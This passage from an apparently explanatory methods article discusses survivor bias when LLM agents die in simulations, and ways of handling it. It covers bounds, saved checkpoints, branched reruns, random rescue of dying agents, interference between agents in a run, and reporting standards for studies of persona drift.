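- If the 20 agents with the highest drift would have died, the remaining 40 have an average of +5, and the effect of scarcity is 15 − 5 = +10.
- If the 20 agents with the lowest drift would have died, the remaining 40 have an average of +15, and the effect is 15 − 15 = 0.

Ignoring sampling error, the true effect lies between 0 and +10, so the data are consistent with scarcity having no effect on drift in these agents.

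The method also works in the earlier comparison of a rich and a poor world, where impressionable agents lose 20 points in either world and the others don't change. Comparing survivors gave an apparent effect of −6. All 100 agents survive in the rich world and 50 in the poor one, so the researcher has to remove half of the rich world's agents. Depending on which are removed, the rest could average anything from −20 to 0. The poor world's survivors average −16, so the bounds on the effect are −16 and +4. They include the correct answer, 0, but the range is too wide to be much use.

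Recording the agents' traits can narrow the range. Suppose the scores are the same as before, and each condition starts with equal numbers of traders and medics. In the control condition, 20 traders survive with a drift of 0, and 40 medics survive, half with +10 and half with +20. Under scarcity, 20 traders and 20 medics survive. If monotonicity holds, the researcher has to remove only 20 medics and no traders from the control group. The control average is then between +5 and +10, and the effect of scarcity is also between +5 and +10, so the researcher can now conclude that scarcity increased drift.

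Monotonicity is often doubtful when outcomes are missing because patients died. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* notes that some patients may survive without a treatment but die with it, even if the treatment helps others. Gonçalves and colleagues make a related assumption to simplify the discussion, but don't claim that it holds in general.

In a shared simulation, monotonicity fails if an aggressive agent dies of thirst under scarcity but survives in the control condition and kills a neighbour who would have survived under scarcity. A few such cases can change the conclusion. In the example with 60 and 40 survivors, if 10 of the scarcity survivors would have died in the control condition, only 30 agents in each condition would survive in both. The researcher therefore has to remove 30 control survivors and 10 scarcity survivors. If half of the scarcity survivors had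 a drift of +10 and half had +20, the bounds widen from between 0 and +10 to between −3.3 and +13.3. Without any assumption about who survives, survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent don't guarantee that any agent would survive in both conditions.

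## What can be settled by changing the simulation?

Statistical corrections rely on assumptions because nobody can observe what would have happened to the agents that left if they had stayed. Researchers can replace some of these assumptions with experiments by saving, copying and restarting agents. But most of these experiments also change the agents' environment, which can introduce new errors.

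### Saving agents often

The simplest change is to save every agent's state often enough that a recent copy exists when the agent dies. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of programming agents, saving a state took an average of 4.38 seconds and used 13.94 megabytes after compression. At those rates, saving 25 agents every five steps for 300 steps would take under two hours and use about 21 gigabytes. Agents whose state consists of a few text files would need far less.

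If the software saves each agent's state every five steps, an agent that dies at step 19 was last saved at step 15, and any change in its last four steps is lost. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), which searches for the step at which an agent's task went wrong, uses intervals of five steps up to step 50 and ten after that. In a study of deaths, the software could instead hold each agent's last ten states in temporary storage and save them permanently if the agent dies.

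The saved state also has to include more than the agent's conversation. The method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) stores the complete state of the program, including changes that the agent's tools have made to its environment. In a shared world, the saved state would include the other agents, the remaining water and any undelivered messages.

Saving data frequently gives researchers a score from shortly before each agent's death, which they need to detect whether survival depended on how agents changed. It can't show how the dead agents would have changed if they had survived.

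### Questioning a copy of a dead agent

If a study measures drift by asking questions, the researcher can restore a dead agent's last saved state, ask the copy the questions the survivors were asked, and then delete the copy. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) already test agents at checkpoints without changing their stored memories, although those agents are still running.

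A single answer from a copy can mislead, because a model's replies vary at random. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave agents a ten-question personality test twice. In one condition, nothing happened to the agents between the two tests, yet the changes in their scores, added up over five traits, averaged 0.76 points in one scenario and 0.71 in another. These changes disappeared when the researchers retested the saved agents with random sampling turned off. Asking each copy several times, or turning off sampling, therefore helps separate drift from noise.

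A more basic objection is that the copy has no experience of the time after the agent's death. If a researcher tells a copy of an agent that died at step 40 that it is now step 200, the model may invent 160 steps of history and base its answer on them. The question should instead refer to the moment when the state was saved. Even then, an agent about to die of thirst may answer differently from one that is safe. Comparing it with copies of survivors saved when they were equally short of water would help separate the effect of the crisis from other differences.

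### Removing death

A researcher can also run the simulation without deaths, for example by letting agents continue when their water reaches zero. Every agent then has a score at every step, so the average change needs no correction for survivor bias. Ng and colleagues plan a related comparison for MicroVerse but have not yet run it. It would use plentiful resources or idle agents to test whether self-descriptions change as much without pressure to survive.

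Removing death may also remove the pressure under study. In the Energy Society, donations stopped once no agent was shutting down. If fear of death changes a persona, researchers can't measure how much in a world without death. The prompt could still threaten agents with death, but they would stop believing the threat once they saw a neighbour survive without water.

Rewriting the prompt to promise safety has a different problem, because changing the text a model reads can change what kind of person it plays, as Lin and colleagues found with simulated users. The difference between the two worlds would then partly be a difference between characters. It is safer to change the rule in the software and leave the prompt alone. Both worlds then run under the same rules until the first agent runs out of water, so any earlier difference in drift must be due to chance. A later difference includes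 all the effects of the deaths, even those on agents that saw them.

### The same events for every persona

*THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both deaths and neighbours. Each agent plays an investor who is overconfident, averse to losses or inclined to follow the crowd. On each of 102 trading days in 2025, it receives the price of one stock, news, company filings and what its last decision earned, then chooses to buy, hold or sell. Every persona sees the same recorded prices and news, which its decisions can't affect. Each decision counts for one day only and no loss ends a run, so every run is complete. There are 360 runs with a persona (four models, two stocks, three personas, three ways of presenting each persona and five repetitions) and 40 without.

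A rule that closed losing accounts would have created survivor bias. When GPT-5.4-mini traded Apple shares after reading one worked example, its overconfident investors finished with an average cumulative log return of −39.9 per cent, compared with −14.3 per cent for the crowd-followers and 0.1 per cent for the loss-averse. If accounts had closed at −25 per cent, most of the overconfident investors would have dropped out, and the later averages would have described mainly the other two personas.

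With the simplest prompts, the personas' decisions differed significantly from those of agents without a persona in all 24 comparisons. But complete records don't guarantee that a stable result reflects a stable character. When playing an overconfident Tesla investor, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought every day in all five runs, whatever the news, which Wang and colleagues treat as a collapse into a fixed habit. GPT-5.4-mini was too inconsistent in the same role, and its final returns had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs.

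THEATRON's main measures compare whole runs, so they show whether a persona influences behaviour but not whether that influence fades. A researcher could test for fading by starting fresh agents on day 52 and comparing their later decisions with those of agents that had traded since day 1. Both groups would face the same market, so a consistent difference would come from the longer history. The design still couldn't show how scarcity or other agents change a persona, because it contains neither.

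### Running the same moment twice

To find out what a death changed, a researcher can return to a point shortly before it and continue the run in two ways, once without interference from outside and once with water for the dying agent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, create such branches by replaying a run. The software sets up the original population again and feeds in its recorded actions up to the chosen step, after which the models make new decisions. In one example, an eight-step simulation of spreading opinions splits after step 4, and one branch receives a media campaign at step 5. The effect at a later step t is

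effect(t) = Y(t, with the change) − Y(t, without it)

where Y can be any measurement. Both branches have the same history up to the split, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the change alone. For a single pair of branches this is too strong, because the models' replies also vary at random after the split. The protocol in *RippleCP* repeats unstable comparisons because the difference within a pair can change sign from one repetition to the next. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes many continuations from each point, including some in which nothing changes except the random draw. These show how much the outcome varies without any intervention.

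Continuations can also show when an agent became likely to fail. The method in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* runs eight continuations from each saved point and calculates the share that succeed. Where this share differs by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring points, it adds continuations from halfway between them, and repeats this until it finds the step at which the chance of success dropped. Tracing the chance of success through one run takes 331 continuations on average. If it tracked deaths instead of failures, the same search could find the step at which an agent became likely to die. The saved files would then show whether its persona had already changed by that step.

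Repeated runs also weaken the objection that researchers can't identify which individuals the survivor average causal effect describes. A researcher can run the same 25 agents 20 times in a harsh world and 20 times in a mild one, and count how often each agent survives in each. The effect describes the agents that nearly always survive in both. These counts are still estimates, and an agent that survives all 20 runs in one world could have a true risk of death there as high as 14 per cent.

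Branching can work with large populations. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets emergency planners branch and compare simulated evacuations with 12,278 agents. To keep the system fast, the agents have only recent context and no long-term memory. Agents in a study of persona drift would usually need to remember more of their past, which makes them harder to copy faithfully.

A restored agent may not behave like the original if something is missing from the saved state. *RippleCP*, for instance, does not save running processes and uses a transcript to rebuild what the agent sees. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends measuring how often restored agents and originals agree under the same fixed test, and criticises *Causal Agent Replay* for reporting no such figure. Even a perfect copy doesn't guarantee a sound experiment.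 *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a branch "does not by itself prove causal identification" and that researchers must also state their controls, repetitions and possible confounders.

### Rescuing a random share of dying agents

Branching a run at every death would take a lot of compute. Rescuing agents at random within a single run would take less. Whenever an agent is about to die, the software has a one-in-five chance of rescuing it by supplying enough water to keep it alive until the end of the run. In the analysis, each rescued agent counts five times, for itself and for four agents that died.

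In the example where only group A becomes kinder, 50 of the 100 agents are about to die. Forty are from group A and have risen by 20 points, and ten are from group B and have not changed. Suppose the lottery rescues ten of them, eight from group A and two from group B. Of the 50 agents that survive without help, ten have risen by 20 points and forty have not changed. The estimated average change for all 100 agents is

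[10 × 20 + 40 × 0 + 5 × (8 × 20 + 2 × 0)] / 100 = 1,000 / 100 = +10

The estimate of +10 is correct, whereas the agents that survived without rescue show +4. Scores saved just before the deaths would also have given +10, because no agent in this example changes afterwards. Rescuing the agents provides evidence on whether they do change. If the eight rescued agents from group A went on to gain another 20 points, the estimate would be +18. Without a rescue, the researcher would have to assume either +10 or +18.

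Random rescue has an advantage over ordinary inverse probability weighting because the researcher sets the probabilities instead of estimating them. It also works when a whole group would otherwise die. If all 50 agents in group A were about to die and all of group B survived, ten rescued agents, each with a weight of 5, would again give +10, while weighting the survivors could only give 0.

The estimate depends partly on which agents the lottery selects. It rises by 1 point for each additional agent from group A among the ten rescued, and its standard deviation is about 1.1 points. Holding separate lotteries for agents with high and low recent scores would reduce this error. The agents shouldn't know about the lottery, since the prospect of rescue could make them more reckless. A rescued agent also needs protection until the end of the study. Otherwise it would enter the lottery again at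 its next crisis, and a second rescue would raise its weight to 25.

Survey researchers have long used the same idea. In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed posting a questionnaire to a sample of people and then sending interviewers to a random share of those who did not reply. Each interview counts for several people who were not followed up. In a similar method that medical researchers call double sampling, staff trace a random share of the patients who have stopped attending a clinic. These methods recover scores that already exist, whereas rescuing an agent creates new ones, so the result is an estimate of how agents would have changed if this particular kind of rescue had kept them alive.

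A rescued agent may also use resources that others would have had. In the Energy Society, agents that solve the same job split the reward, so Hansen and colleagues' revived agents could reduce what the others earned. In MicroVerse, where the siphon can support about 18 agents at a water cost of 2, a rescued nineteenth agent would have to take water from the rest. The researcher could give it water from outside the world, but it could still trade with other agents or attack them. Rescuing the agent only in a copy of the world leaves the original run untouched, but the researcher then has to run the copy as well.

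### Why the run counts, not the agent

Interference occurs when one agent's fate or treatment changes the outcomes of other agents in the same run. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) explains that many statistical methods assume there is no interference. If agents do affect one another, the estimate from the lottery describes rescued agents in a world where most dying agents still die. They might change differently in a more crowded world where everyone is rescued.

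One remedy is to assign whole groups to a condition. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a cluster design in which members of a group may affect one another in any way, as long as the groups don't affect each other. Running this design alongside one that assigns individuals can reveal interference, because the two should otherwise give similar results. For example, a researcher could rescue a fifth of the dying agents in some runs and all of them in others. If the rescued agents drift by different amounts in the two sets of runs, the number of rescues probably affects drift.

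Separate runs make good groups because nothing passes between them, as long as the software keeps their data apart. The run is then the unit of replication, so a study with one run per condition has only one observation of each condition, no matter how many agents it contains.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much agents in the same run resemble one another. They used the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 when they are identical. With m agents in a run, the number of agents has to be divided by

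design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

to give the number of independent agents that would carry the same information. For eight agents per run, their highest estimate of ρ, 0.129, gives a design effect of about 1.9, so the eight are worth about four. With 25 agents per run, the same correlation would give 4.1, and the 225 agent records from MicroVerse's nine pilot runs would be worth about 55.

The evidence for dependence in this experiment is mixed, since the lowest estimate of ρ was slightly negative. In the two scenarios, agents that talked to one another for 30 rounds shifted by 0.92 and 0.91 points more than agents with no rounds. Agents that wrote alone for 30 rounds shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than agents with no rounds, and the difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant. Much of the shift may therefore come from a longer history rather than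 from interaction. The case for counting runs is stronger in a world like MicroVerse, where agents compete for water and can kill one another.

MicroVerse's pilot had three runs at each water cost, so a comparison of two costs uses six runs, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run at one cost showed more drift than every run at the other, a split that clean in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 20, or 10 per cent. By this test, no difference between two costs could reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. Four runs at each cost would lower the minimum to 2 in 70, or about 3 per cent. A steady trend across all three costs could pass the test with nine runs, because they can be divided into three groups of three in 1,680 ways. But the database fault in the pilot makes it doubtful that the runs were fully separate.

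Nine runs are enough to show that something can happen, such as an agent describing itself as capable of self-deception, but they give only a rough idea of how often it happens. Mire survived four of the nine, and even if all nine had used the same water cost, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its survival rate would be 14 to 79 per cent. More runs would narrow this range, but they would still involve the same 25 characters. Ng and colleagues note that the records are "not 225 independent draws from a population".

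### What to report

Akkil and colleagues gave no dates of death for Emergence World, and Ng and colleagues did not report how long agents lived in MicroVerse's pilot. Both gaps left open questions that a short table could have helped to answer. A study of drift in agents that can leave should report:

- the number of agents still present at each measurement, for each condition and type of persona
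- when and why each agent left, with separate counts for deaths, temporary shutdowns, crashes and exhausted budgets
- any agents or runs that the researchers excluded, and whether they set the rule in advance, as Ng and colleagues did for runs with too many technical errors
- the last saved state of every agent, including those that died, and the step it comes from
- the number of independent runs in each condition, with the uncertainty calculated from differences between runs
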